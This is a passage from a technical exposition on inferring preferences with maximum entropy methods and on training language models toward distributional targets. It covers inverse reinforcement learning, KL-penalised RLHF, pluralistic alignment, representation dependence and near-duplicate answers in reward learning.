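One remedy is to let the model's average differ slightly from the record's. With a tolerance of 0.1, seven scenic mornings out of ten give a weight of 0.41, and ten out of ten give 2.20. Ziebart and colleagues note in the 2008 paper that such a tolerance amounts to penalizing large weights, as a Bayesian prior would. Choi and Kim show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that most earlier methods can be described as finding the single most probable reward function under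 some prior. Even with the tolerance, the assistant still has only a single estimate.

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood also differs from the maximum entropy model. It scores each action separately, by the best reward the person could still obtain after it. Ziebart and colleagues object that this favours routes with few branches. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch of road, a driver choosing turn by turn takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, whereas the maximum entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third.

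An assistant could avoid that problem and still keep a posterior by using the maximum causal entropy model as its likelihood. The main obstacle is computation. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that Bayesian methods had worked only in fairly simple environments, while methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to simulated robots with many moving parts.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips.

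They described routes by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Each model knew where a trip began and ended, and had to predict the route:

| Model | Average share of the distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% |
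| Action by action, then the cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum margin method looks for weights under which the driver's route beats every alternative by a clear margin. Maximum entropy did significantly better than all the other models, though its lead over the action-by-action ones was only one to three percentage points. It also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times the probability that the action-by-action model did, on a geometric average. (Rawat and Rust report the result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, but that figure is the average share of distance.)

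The researchers then used the fitted model as a likelihood to infer, from the first part of a trip, which of five destinations the driver was heading for. They kept a posterior over destinations but treated the reward weights as known.

Researchers have since applied the approach at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 Google Maps project that learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

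### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even an unlimited record of someone's choices may not reveal what they want. Suppose the scenic road is the only one that passes a bakery. The commuter would take that road 70% of the time whether she had a reward of 0.85 for driving on it or for reaching the bakery. If the bakery moves to the main road, she will still take the scenic road 70% of the time under the first reward, but only 30% under the second.

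More generally, moving reward from an action to the situation it leads to can leave behaviour unchanged in the original environment but change it in a new one. Gleave and Toyer prove that such a shift doesn't affect maximum causal entropy behaviour either, so choosing the model with the greatest entropy cannot identify the right reward. In an extreme case described by Rawat and Rust, an observer can always treat the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward for that action. These rewards fit the recorded behaviour perfectly but add no information about what the person wants.

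More data of the same kind will not help. One solution is to fix the reward of some reference action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction online, in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting to zero. This let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from her hopes for later ones. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong, even though the model still fits the data perfectly.

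The other solution is to watch the person in a different environment. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The assistant could therefore learn a lot from the first few weeks after the bakery moves, or it could ask the commuter why she takes the scenic road.

### Demonstrators who err or are still learning

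Maximum entropy methods work well even when demonstrations contain random mistakes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey simulated a hovering helicopter and added noise to its controls during five short demonstration flights. The maximum margin method learned a poor controller, because no reward function made the noisy flights optimal. Maximum causal entropy produced a controller that performed better than the demonstrations.

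Mistaken beliefs are harder to handle. If the commuter takes the scenic road because she wrongly thinks it is faster, a positive weight on scenery misrepresents what she wants. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study that traced poor serving choices by professional tennis players to distorted beliefs about their chances. The researchers could infer those beliefs because they already knew the players wanted to win. An assistant often knows neither the person's beliefs nor her goals.

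People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss from not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify the learner's best option well enough by copying her latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values each option. For example, a commuter who settles on the scenic road may like it slightly more or far more than the main road.

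The second kind chooses according to the Boltzmann model, using estimates of her own rewards that become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can infer her rewards by matching the average frequencies of her choices, because her early mistakes matter less as the record grows. But the observer has to know β and fix the total of the rewards, since adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change her choice probabilities.

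These results lead to opposite conclusions about how to use the commuter's record. Suppose she took the main road for the first 30 mornings and the scenic road for the next 70. The average gives a weight of 0.85, but she may have tried both and settled firmly on the scenic road. If she instead took the scenic road for 70 mornings and then the main road for 30, the weight is still 0.85, although she now seems to prefer the main road.

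### When averages are enough

If the Boltzmann model is right and the designer has listed the right features, the likelihood depends only on the averages and the number of mornings, so nothing else in the record bears on the weights. Matching the averages then gives a good estimate and leaves out only the uncertainty around it. Matching averages is also the natural choice when the assistant has nothing more, for example because a navigation company releases only monthly totals. The conditional limit theorem supports maximum entropy in some such cases.

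When the model is wrong, the averages can hide the evidence against it. Suppose the commuter's 40 coffee stops were all on the scenic road:

| Type of morning | Her record | Maximum entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic road with coffee | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Scenic road without coffee | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Main road with coffee | 0 | 0.12 |
| Main road without coffee | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The model matches both averages but still predicts that she stops for coffee on the main road, which she never does. A designer could add "coffee on the scenic road" as a third feature, but would first have to think of it or compare the model's predictions with the full record.

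The assistant is using maximum entropy to build a model of the commuter's behaviour, not to revise its own credences, so the Friedman–Shimony theorem is no objection here. The assistant can then condition on what she did each morning, in order, and consider other explanations alongside a constant preference. One such explanation is that she switches roads once, on an unknown day, and sticks to her current road 95% of the time. If she took the main road for 30 mornings and then the scenic road for 70, that record is more than 10^22 times as probable under this explanation as under a constant 70% chance of taking the scenic road.

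## Language models trained to meet quotas

A developer can constrain what an AI system produces, as well as how it models a person's behaviour. For example, the developer might require that half of the biographies the system writes are about women. This is a decision about outputs, so the developer doesn't need evidence that half is the true figure. Minimising relative entropy meets the requirement while changing the system as little as possible.

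A language model is a probability distribution over the texts it could produce. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, separate pointwise requirements, which every text must meet, from distributional ones, which apply only to proportions across all texts. They aim for the distribution that meets the requirements with the least relative entropy to the original model. They want to stay close to the original because its text is fluent, and systems trained only to raise a score often drift into repetitive or incoherent text.

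### Every biography, or half of them

Suppose 10% of a model's biographies are about women. If every biography must be about a woman, the target distribution comes from ordinary conditioning, which removes all the others and multiplies the probability of each remaining text by 10. If half must be about women, it comes from Jeffrey conditioning, which multiplies the probability of each of those texts by 5 and of each of the others by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so any two biographies of women keep their relative probabilities.

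When the quota is an average score, the solution has the general exponential form. Suppose a model writes short, medium and long answers equally often, and the developer wants an average length of 2.5. The target share of each length then equals the credence the assistant gave it after hearing "the average length she wants is 2.5", but the shares describe the model's outputs rather than beliefs about one user.

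Keeping the old proportions also keeps old imbalances. Suppose half of the original biographies are about athletes, and women are the subject of 2% of those and 18% of the rest. Once the model meets the overall quota, women are the subject of 16% of the athletes' biographies and 66% of the others. Athletes also fall from 50% to 32% of all biographies, although the developer didn't ask for this.

The developer might instead require that half of the biographies of athletes be about women. Like the officer's message to Judy Benjamin, this requirement sets a conditional probability, and it likewise makes the condition less probable, so the share of biographies about athletes falls from 50% to 22%. Judy had to ask whether her evidence justified such a shift, but a developer who dislikes it can add a requirement that athletes stay at 50%.

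### Training a model towards the target

The exponential formula gives the relative weight of any two texts, but a language model can't use it directly to write one, because the model produces text one small piece at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore work in two steps.

They first find the multiplier λ from a sample of the original model's texts. If 100 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women, each of those 100 gets a weight of exp(λ) and each of the other 900 gets a weight of 1. The weighted share of biographies about women is one half when exp(λ) = 9.

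They then train a copy of the model. The program samples texts and makes each one more probable, in proportion to its target weight divided by its probability under the model that produced it. At the start, a biography of a woman counts nine times as much as any other. When the copy gets closer to the target than the model supplying the samples, the program starts sampling from the copy. Training minimises the relative entropy of the target with respect to the trained model, which is large if the trained model gives very little probability to texts that the target includes.

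Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, after training it further on Wikipedia biographies. They imposed the quota for women alone and the four quotas for professions together:

| Subject of the biography | Share required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | about 36% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | about 20% |
| Art | 40% | 10–11% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
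| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Every share moved toward its quota, but the increases fell well short. When the researchers required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 74.7% of the model's biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. The target itself meets the quotas almost exactly, so most of the shortfall comes from the training.

The method preserved variety. In a test that required very positive texts, an existing method based on reinforcement learning produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples.

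### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

That existing method was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard sequence that Zeng and colleagues describe, developers first train a model on example answers, then learn a reward function from people's comparisons, and finally train the model to score well on that function. The last stage maximises

E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀)

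where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and r(x) is the reward for text x. The optimum is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z

This is the exponential solution again, with 1/β as the multiplier. If biographies of women earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, setting β to 1/ln 9, or about 0.455, raises their share from 10% to 50%. A quota and a penalised reward can therefore have the same target, differing only in whether the developer chooses the share or β.

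Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general relation for a yes-or-no reward:

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A/(1 − A))

Here A is the original share of texts that earn the reward, and μ is their share under the optimum. With β set to 0.455, a model that starts at 1% reaches only 8%, but one that starts at 50% reaches 90%. For this reason, Dymetman considers μ more meaningful than β, though the developer has to estimate A to use it.

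As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the original model conditioned on earning the reward, but training with a very small β may end elsewhere. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns the reward if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify. The model's only input is the previous digit, so it has no access to the first digit when it writes the last. With β = 0.1, it learned to write 000 about 97% of the time, which earns nearly the full reward but leaves the other eight valid sequences rare. A biography model could likewise satisfy "every biography must be about a woman" by writing one biography over and over.

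In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) make the conditioned model an explicit target, which avoids relying on a small β. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs that a program could check, using a family of distances that ranges between the two directions of relative entropy. Distances near the direction Khalifa and colleagues used gave the best chance that at least one of 256 attempts would succeed, while those near the other direction made a single attempt more likely to succeed. The direction matters because the model can only approximate its target.

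### What plays the part of evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the original model as a prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as a posterior. The mathematics is correct. Dividing the training objective by −β gives

D(π‖π₀) − E[r(x)]/β

which is the expression that Bayes's rule minimises, with r(x)/β in place of the log-likelihood.

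It is less clear what the model has observed. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. In a more concrete version, a reviewer reads the original model's biographies and approves every one about a woman and one in nine of the others. Out of 1,000 biographies, she approves the 100 about women and 100 of the other 900. Conditioning on her approval therefore gives the optimum for β = 0.455.

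The hypotheses in this inference, though, are texts she might have approved, not accounts of what people want. The rate of one in nine comes from the β the developer chose, not from watching anyone review biographies.

Repeating the training shows how it differs from updating on real evidence. If the developer runs the same stage again from the trained model, with the same reward and β, the target share of women rises from 50% to 90%, although nobody has supplied new information. A Bayesian who heard the same report twice would count it only once. Imposing the quota again would leave the share at 50%, just as a second Jeffrey update to 0.9 changed nothing.

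Developers fit the reward function to comparisons before the penalised stage, and any learning about people happens then. The penalised stage takes that function as given, so it can't reveal that the comparisons misrepresent what users want. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function is only a proxy. In the studies they cite, the people making comparisons agreed with one another 68–72% of the time and with the researchers 63–77% of the time.

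The spread of a model's outputs also differs from uncertainty about preferences. An assistant that is 60% sure a user wants long answers should probably write long answers every time, or ask her, rather than write them 60% of the time. A developer may be certain that she wants half of all biographies to be about women. Korbak and colleagues similarly say that a model should not produce only its single best text, even if the reward function is perfect.

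Their view is still useful for engineering, because it separates choosing the right target from approximating it well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise treats the size of the penalty as the strength of an update, so a large penalty allows only a modest update. But according to the paper, the formal result probably doesn't describe practice closely, since explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

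### An entropy bonus instead of a penalty

A developer could drop the original model from the formula and reward high entropy instead. The optimal distribution is then proportional to exp(r(x)/α), where α is the weight on entropy. This amounts to starting from a uniform prior over all possible texts, most of which are gibberish.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this on a summarising task using Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the entropy bonus with the usual penalty and had another language model judge the summaries against reference ones. They were looking for overoptimisation, where the score on the learned reward function keeps rising while the texts get worse.

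All three model sizes overoptimised with the entropy bonus, whatever its weight, at a learning rate where the penalty worked well. A lower learning rate kept the smallest and largest models stable. The smallest then improved on its starting point, but did about as well with the entropy weight set to zero. The middle-sized model still overoptimised at the lower rate and never beat its starting point.

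Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the relative entropy penalty grows as a model drifts, which pulls it back towards the original. The entropy bonus rewards texts to which the model assigns low probability, so nothing pulls it back. When they penalised entropy instead, the smallest model stopped overoptimising, but the middle-sized one still didn't improve reliably. Restricting the size of each update didn't help the middle-sized model either.

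They ran each configuration only once and on a single task, so the odd pattern across sizes could be chance. The result also doesn't apply to every method without a reference model. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, is successful without one. They show that it follows from the same maximum entropy formula once you add its designers' adjustments for text length and for the margin between answers. The fixed data and the margin may provide some of the stability that other methods get from the reference model.

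These experiments are about how to train a model, not how an assistant should revise its credences, but they illustrate why the choice of prior matters so much when the possibilities are texts. A uniform prior is reasonable over three answer lengths, whereas over strings of characters it discards everything the original model learned about language.

### Matching a population's answers

Quotas can also come from surveys. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect disagreement among people instead of giving everyone the same preferred answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three aims: covering the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a specified viewpoint, and giving each answer as often as a chosen population does, which is the only one of the three that sets a quota.

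When a survey reports the share of people who chose each answer, those shares already determine the distribution, so maximum entropy is not needed. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters directly on the shares of Americans who chose each answer in opinion surveys. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. The model also became less accurate on a general-knowledge test. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but tended to stop its jokes before the punchline.

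Gains can also be uneven across models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used two surveys to adjust four models' answers and tested the models on a third. With the basic prompt, the models' average opinion-alignment score rose from 78.7 to 83.5, but almost all the improvement came from the two largest models.

Telling a model its quotas is often not enough to make it meet them. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that a small model could describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When asked to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

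Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because no single answer violates a quota. If a program scores a whole group of answers and gives each the same score, a common training method that compares answers within the group has nothing to reinforce. Arabi and colleagues instead score each answer by

2 × (its target share − its share among the other answers in the group)

Suppose the model writes 64 biographies, 16 of them about women, and the quota is that half be about women. Each biography of a woman scores 0.52 and each of the others scores −0.49, so training makes biographies of women more common. As their share approaches half, the scores approach zero.

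Arabi and colleagues trained the model on opinion surveys and draws from an urn. The training removed 80–92% of the excess error on new prompts of the same kinds and 61–72% on an unfamiliar task about book preferences. Most of these prompts stated the distribution, but the error still fell by 56–69% when the model had to infer it from the context. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 2.1 percentage points.

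Developers still have to decide whose answers a model should match, because it can match a population's overall answers perfectly and get the groups within it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall share of 50%. Developers can set separate targets for smaller groups, but these are estimated from fewer answers. If 60% of 40 respondents choose an option, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

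A quota for a population is also little help in deciding how to treat one person. If half of all users want short answers and half want long ones, a model that picks a length at random meets the quota but gives each user the wrong length half the time. To do better, it has to learn which length each user wants.

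## How the answer depends on the list of possibilities

Maximum entropy can give two answers to the same question if two people list the possibilities differently. Seidenfeld shows this in Result 2 of *Entropy and Uncertainty*, with a die whose expected roll is 55/14, or about 3.93. One description of the die lists its six faces. A finer one lists fourteen outcomes, of which one shows a 1, two show a 2, three show a 3, two show a 4, three show a 5 and three show a 6. Maximum entropy gives the faces these probabilities:

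| Outcomes listed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| Fourteen | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

The constraint requires an average of 55/14. The fourteen outcomes on the finer list already have that average when they are equally likely, so the constraint has no effect there. The six faces on the shorter list average only 3.5 when equally likely, so maximum entropy makes each face about 1.16 times as probable as the face numbered one lower.

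The difference comes from the way entropy adds up. If face i covers n_i of the listed outcomes and has probability q_i, the greatest entropy possible on the finer list is

H = −Σ q_i log q_i + Σ q_i log n_i

The first term is the entropy of the faces alone. The second term gives more weight to faces that the list splits into more outcomes, even though splitting a face doesn't make the die more likely to land on it.

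The same thing can happen to an assistant that is learning how long its answers should be. Suppose a developer replaces "long" with two options, "long with headings" and "long without headings". For an average length of 2.5, maximum entropy with the original three options gives short, medium and long answers probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. With four options, it gives 0.143 to short, 0.214 to medium and 0.643 to the two long options together, although the assistant has learned nothing new about length.

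### Carrying the prior over

Minimum relative entropy gives the same answer on both lists if the learner carries its prior over from one to the other. For the die, relative entropy splits into two parts:

D(outcomes) = D(faces) + Σ q(face) × D(outcomes within that face)

The average restricts only the probabilities of the faces, so the learner can make the second part zero by keeping the old proportions within each face. This leaves the six-face problem. Likewise, an assistant that splits its credence of 1/3 in "long" into two credences of 1/6 still ends with 0.616 for long answers, or 0.308 for each kind. Halpern and Koller prove in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that the same holds for any constraint on the shorter list.

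But the learner still needs a prior to carry over. Someone who knows nothing about the die has to choose between 1/6 for each face and 1/14 for each outcome, and conditioning doesn't settle that choice either. If she learns that the roll was at least 4, conditioning the first prior gives 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each, while conditioning the second gives them 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Halpern and Koller point out that most of the standard problems with maximum entropy already arise when someone conditions a uniform prior.

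### When two descriptions are equivalent

Halpern and Koller begin with an object about which nobody knows anything. If the only available description is "colourful", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. Now suppose the descriptions are "red", "blue" and "green", and an object is colourful if at least one of them fits. Maximum entropy treats the eight combinations of true and false as equally likely, and seven of them count as colourful, so the probability becomes 7/8.

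In the second example, the constraint is that half of all birds fly. If the descriptions are "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations. Making them equally likely satisfies the constraint and gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is a bird. If the descriptions are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three combinations, because every flying bird is a bird. Making these equally likely also satisfies the constraint, but the probability that the object is a bird is 2/3.

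Judy Benjamin's answer also depends on how the possibilities are listed. If her map showed Blue territory as one area and she gave all three areas equal credence, minimum relative entropy would put her credence in Blue at 0.363 after she heard "3:1", instead of 0.533. Most of this difference comes from her starting credence in Blue, which would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Halpern and Koller use translations between lists to define when two descriptions are equivalent. A translation matches each event on one list with an event on the other and preserves "or" and "not". It is faithful if one event implies another exactly when their translations do. For example, a faithful translation cannot turn "price-minded" and "accepts late delivery" into the same event, because that would add the information that the two traits always go together.

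An inference procedure, in their terms, selects from the distributions that satisfy the constraints, and its conclusions are whatever is true of all the selected ones. Logical entailment selects every distribution that satisfies the constraints, while maximum entropy selects one. A procedure is representation independent if faithfully translating the constraints never changes its conclusions, except to translate them in the same way.

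### How little such a procedure can conclude

This requirement is very strong. Suppose a procedure, given no information, assigns probability α to an object being colourful, where α is neither 0 nor 1. Now take a second list with four exclusive possibilities: red, blue, green and colourless. One faithful translation turns "colourful" into "red", so "red" must also have probability α, and similar translations give the same probability to "blue" and "green". But another faithful translation turns "colourful" into "red, blue or green", which must then have probability α too. The three colours together would have probability both 3α and α, which is impossible because α is not 0.

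Vaguer conclusions fail in the same way. If the procedure set only a lower bound of 0.1 on the probability of "colourful", then each colour in a list of eleven mutually exclusive colours would have a probability of at least 0.1, and the total would exceed 1.

Halpern and Koller prove that when the information consists only of certainties, a representation-independent procedure is "essentially entailment". If the information neither establishes nor rules out an event, the procedure can add at most that the event's probability is not exactly 0 or 1. When the information is about probabilities, the procedure can add slightly more, but nothing useful. One of their examples strengthens "at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3" and otherwise sticks to entailment.

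Halpern and Koller also consider a stronger condition called robustness. A robust procedure's conclusions about one subject don't change when we add information about how that subject relates to another, provided that the addition has no logical consequences for the first subject. They prove that, whatever the information, a robust procedure can conclude almost nothing beyond what the information logically implies. When the average length is 2.5, for example, the probability of "long" can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75, and a robust procedure can at most exclude the two endpoints.

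In their abstract, they describe this as a result about representation-independent procedures that ignore irrelevant information, but the proof relies on the full strength of robustness. They had claimed the same result in 1995 under a weaker irrelevance condition, but a counterexample disproved that claim.

Representation independence also conflicts with assuming that traits are independent when nothing connects them. Suppose the delivery assistant knows only that a user is price-minded with probability 0.8. By default, it treats her attitude to late delivery as independent of whether she is price-minded. A developer could instead describe the same users by whether they are price-minded and whether they are "typical", where a typical user is either price-minded and accepts late delivery or speed-minded and refuses it. This pair of traits identifies every user just as well, so a representation-independent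 assistant must treat these two traits as independent too.

Price-minded and speed-minded users are then equally likely to be typical. A typical price-minded user accepts late delivery, and a typical speed-minded user refuses it. Since the user's attitude to late delivery is also independent of whether she is price-minded, accepting and refusing must each have probability 1/2. But the assistant could equally have listed three attitudes (refusing, accepting a day's delay and accepting any delay), and the same reasoning would give each of them probability 1/2.

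Halpern and Koller prove that this conflict is general. One of the axioms in Shore and Johnson's defence of minimum relative entropy implies independence by default, so anyone who accepts it must give up representation independence.

### Allowing only some changes of description

Halpern and Koller compromise by requiring conclusions to stay the same only under changes of description that seem reasonable. They would let "colourful" become "red, blue or green", but see no reason to let "red" become "sparrow". The learner starts with a set of priors and updates each by minimum relative entropy. Halpern and Koller prove that its conclusions are preserved under a translation exactly when the priors on the two lists match under that translation.

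Maximum entropy corresponds to a single uniform prior, so its answer stays the same if the new list divides every old possibility into the same number of parts. For example, dividing each face of the die into two outcomes would change nothing. Seidenfeld's list changes the answer because it divides some faces into more outcomes than others.

An assistant can keep independence by default by starting with the set of all priors under which the user's traits are independent. If it is told that she is price-minded with probability 0.8 and accepts late delivery with probability 0.7, it concludes that she has both traits with probability 0.56. If it is told only the first figure, it has no definite view about late delivery. These conclusions stay the same if a developer describes either trait in more detail, but not if the developer mixes the traits together, as "typical" does.

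Jaeger (1998), in *Measure Selection*, distinguishes representation independence from a weaker property, language independence. A rule is language independent if adding a trait that the constraints don't mention leaves its answers unchanged. Maximum entropy is language independent, since an extra yes-or-no trait splits every possibility in two, but it is not representation independent. Given only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9, it sets that probability to 0.5, but if the constraint refers to "plant or animal life" instead of "life", it gives 0.75.

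Some rules fail both tests. One is the centre-of-mass rule, which averages all the distributions that satisfy the constraint. If a coin's probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9, the rule gives 0.75, but it gives 0.729 if the list of possibilities also records whether the coin is a quarter. Grove and Halpern used a version of this rule when they made Judy's distribution over the officer's beliefs uniform, so treating the message as evidence doesn't avoid the problem.

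Jaeger also describes a way to make a rule representation independent. The learner groups all the possibilities that the constraint treats alike, applies the rule to the groups, and leaves the probabilities within each group open. Maximum entropy then gives 0.5 in both Mars problems and always gives the six-face answer for Seidenfeld's die.

One drawback of this method is that many answers become ranges, and some change abruptly. Capping the probability of life on Mars at 0.999 gives an answer of exactly 0.5, but with no cap the answer can be anything from 0 to 1. The method also doesn't take earlier beliefs into account. The officer's message doesn't distinguish between the two Blue quadrants, so Judy would have to merge them and end with a probability of 0.363 for Blue, even though she had good reason to start at 1/2.

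### Duplicate routes

Lists of options cause similar trouble when an assistant infers what someone wants from what she does. The commuter who took the scenic road on 70% of mornings had an inferred weight of 0.85 on scenery. Suppose the map now lists the scenic road as two routes that differ only in which side of a car park they pass, and she still drives one or the other on 70% of mornings. The Boltzmann model requires

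2 exp(θ)/(2 exp(θ) + 1) = 0.7

which gives θ = ln(7/6), or about 0.15. With three such routes the weight would be −0.25, and the assistant would conclude that she dislikes scenery.

A weight of 0.15 would be right if she treated the two routes as separate options. Someone with no preference would then pick a scenic route two-thirds of the time, so 70% would be weak evidence that she likes scenery. If she first decides between scenery and speed and hardly notices the car park, 0.85 is right. People's behaviour can help show which description fits.

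Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model that covers both cases and the ones in between. It divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

P(option) ∝ exp(reward) / Σ similarity to each option

Measured from 0 to 1, the similarity of two identical routes is 1, so each counts as half an option. For the commuter, the results are:

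| How the assistant treats the scenic road | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| One route | 0.85 |
| Two routes, Boltzmann model | 0.15 |
| Two routes with similarity 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Two routes with similarity 1 | 0.85 |

To test the similarity model, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between two equally short paths, one on each side, and 47.5% went left. A second group had two extra paths on the right, also equally short. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, while the similarity model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. In the second group, 41% went left.

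The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann model's prediction but not from the other model's. Only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect from duplicates. Within the right-hand group, people favoured one path over the other two, which neither model predicted.

In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated people behaved according to that model, so the case for the similarity model depends on how real people choose. When the simulated people didn't behave according to the Boltzmann model, it learned too little from demonstrations that resembled many other possible paths and too much from those that resembled few.

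This matters for robots because they usually cannot consider every possible movement and have to compare a demonstration with a random sample. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, then repeated each inference from these demonstrations with ten different samples. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, the similarity model gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. But when they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent for the smallest samples. They suggest that a few unusual demonstrations dominated its conclusions every time, which would make it consistent but not necessarily accurate.

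The similarity model also needs a list of the features by which it compares options. The commuter may care a lot about the car park, perhaps because she often stops there. If the assistant's list leaves out the car park, the assistant will treat two different options as the same.

### Near-copies in language-model training

Developers face a larger version of the problem when they learn a reward function from many people's comparisons of a language model's answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, the standard method works like the Borda rule, a voting system. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. (This is Daniel Halpern, not the Joseph Halpern who worked with Grove and Koller.)

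With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function, the best fit matches each answer's predicted average win rate to its observed one, which is its Borda score. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so the rewards rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Those scores depend on which alternatives the developer included.

Suppose people compare a blunt, a friendly and a formal answer. The blunt one is the favourite of 60% and the least favourite of the other 40%, while 75% prefer the friendly answer to the formal one. The developer then adds a paraphrase of the formal answer that everyone considers equally good:

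| Answer | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Friendly | 0.575 | 0.633 |
| Formal | 0.325 | 0.383 |

The friendly answer moves into first place because it now beats the formal one twice. Nobody's preferences have changed, and 60% of people still prefer the blunt answer to the friendly one.

Halpern and colleagues argue that near-copies are especially likely in this setting. Language models tend to express a few main answers in many ways, and the number of versions of each depends partly on how the developer samples and filters them. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to recognise. The next stage of training can also magnify a small error in the reward if the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak.

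Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a requirement that would avoid this. Adding an answer that is close enough to an existing one should hardly change any reward, and the two should receive nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard method doesn't meet this requirement. Their alternative places answers in a space where similar answers are close together, and weights each answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer, so similar answers split the weight of the region around them. If the two formal answers share the weight of one, the blunt answer ranks first again.

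Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method passes the test if people's rewards change smoothly from one point to the next. They also tried it on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, using the same model to simulate three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest reward under the standard method changed from romance to art. Under the weighted method, the rewards for all three topics changed little.

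This example used a single prompt and simulated readers, and was chosen to illustrate the problem. Procaccia and colleagues don't say how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. Their proofs also assume that every pair of answers has been compared many times, but a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first.

A deeper limit is that the weights depend on how the developer sets up the space. The weighted method approximates what the standard method would learn if it included every point in the space equally. It therefore replaces a uniform distribution over the sampled answers with a uniform distribution over the space. If the developer stretched one dimension so that differences in tone counted for more than differences in content, the weights would change.

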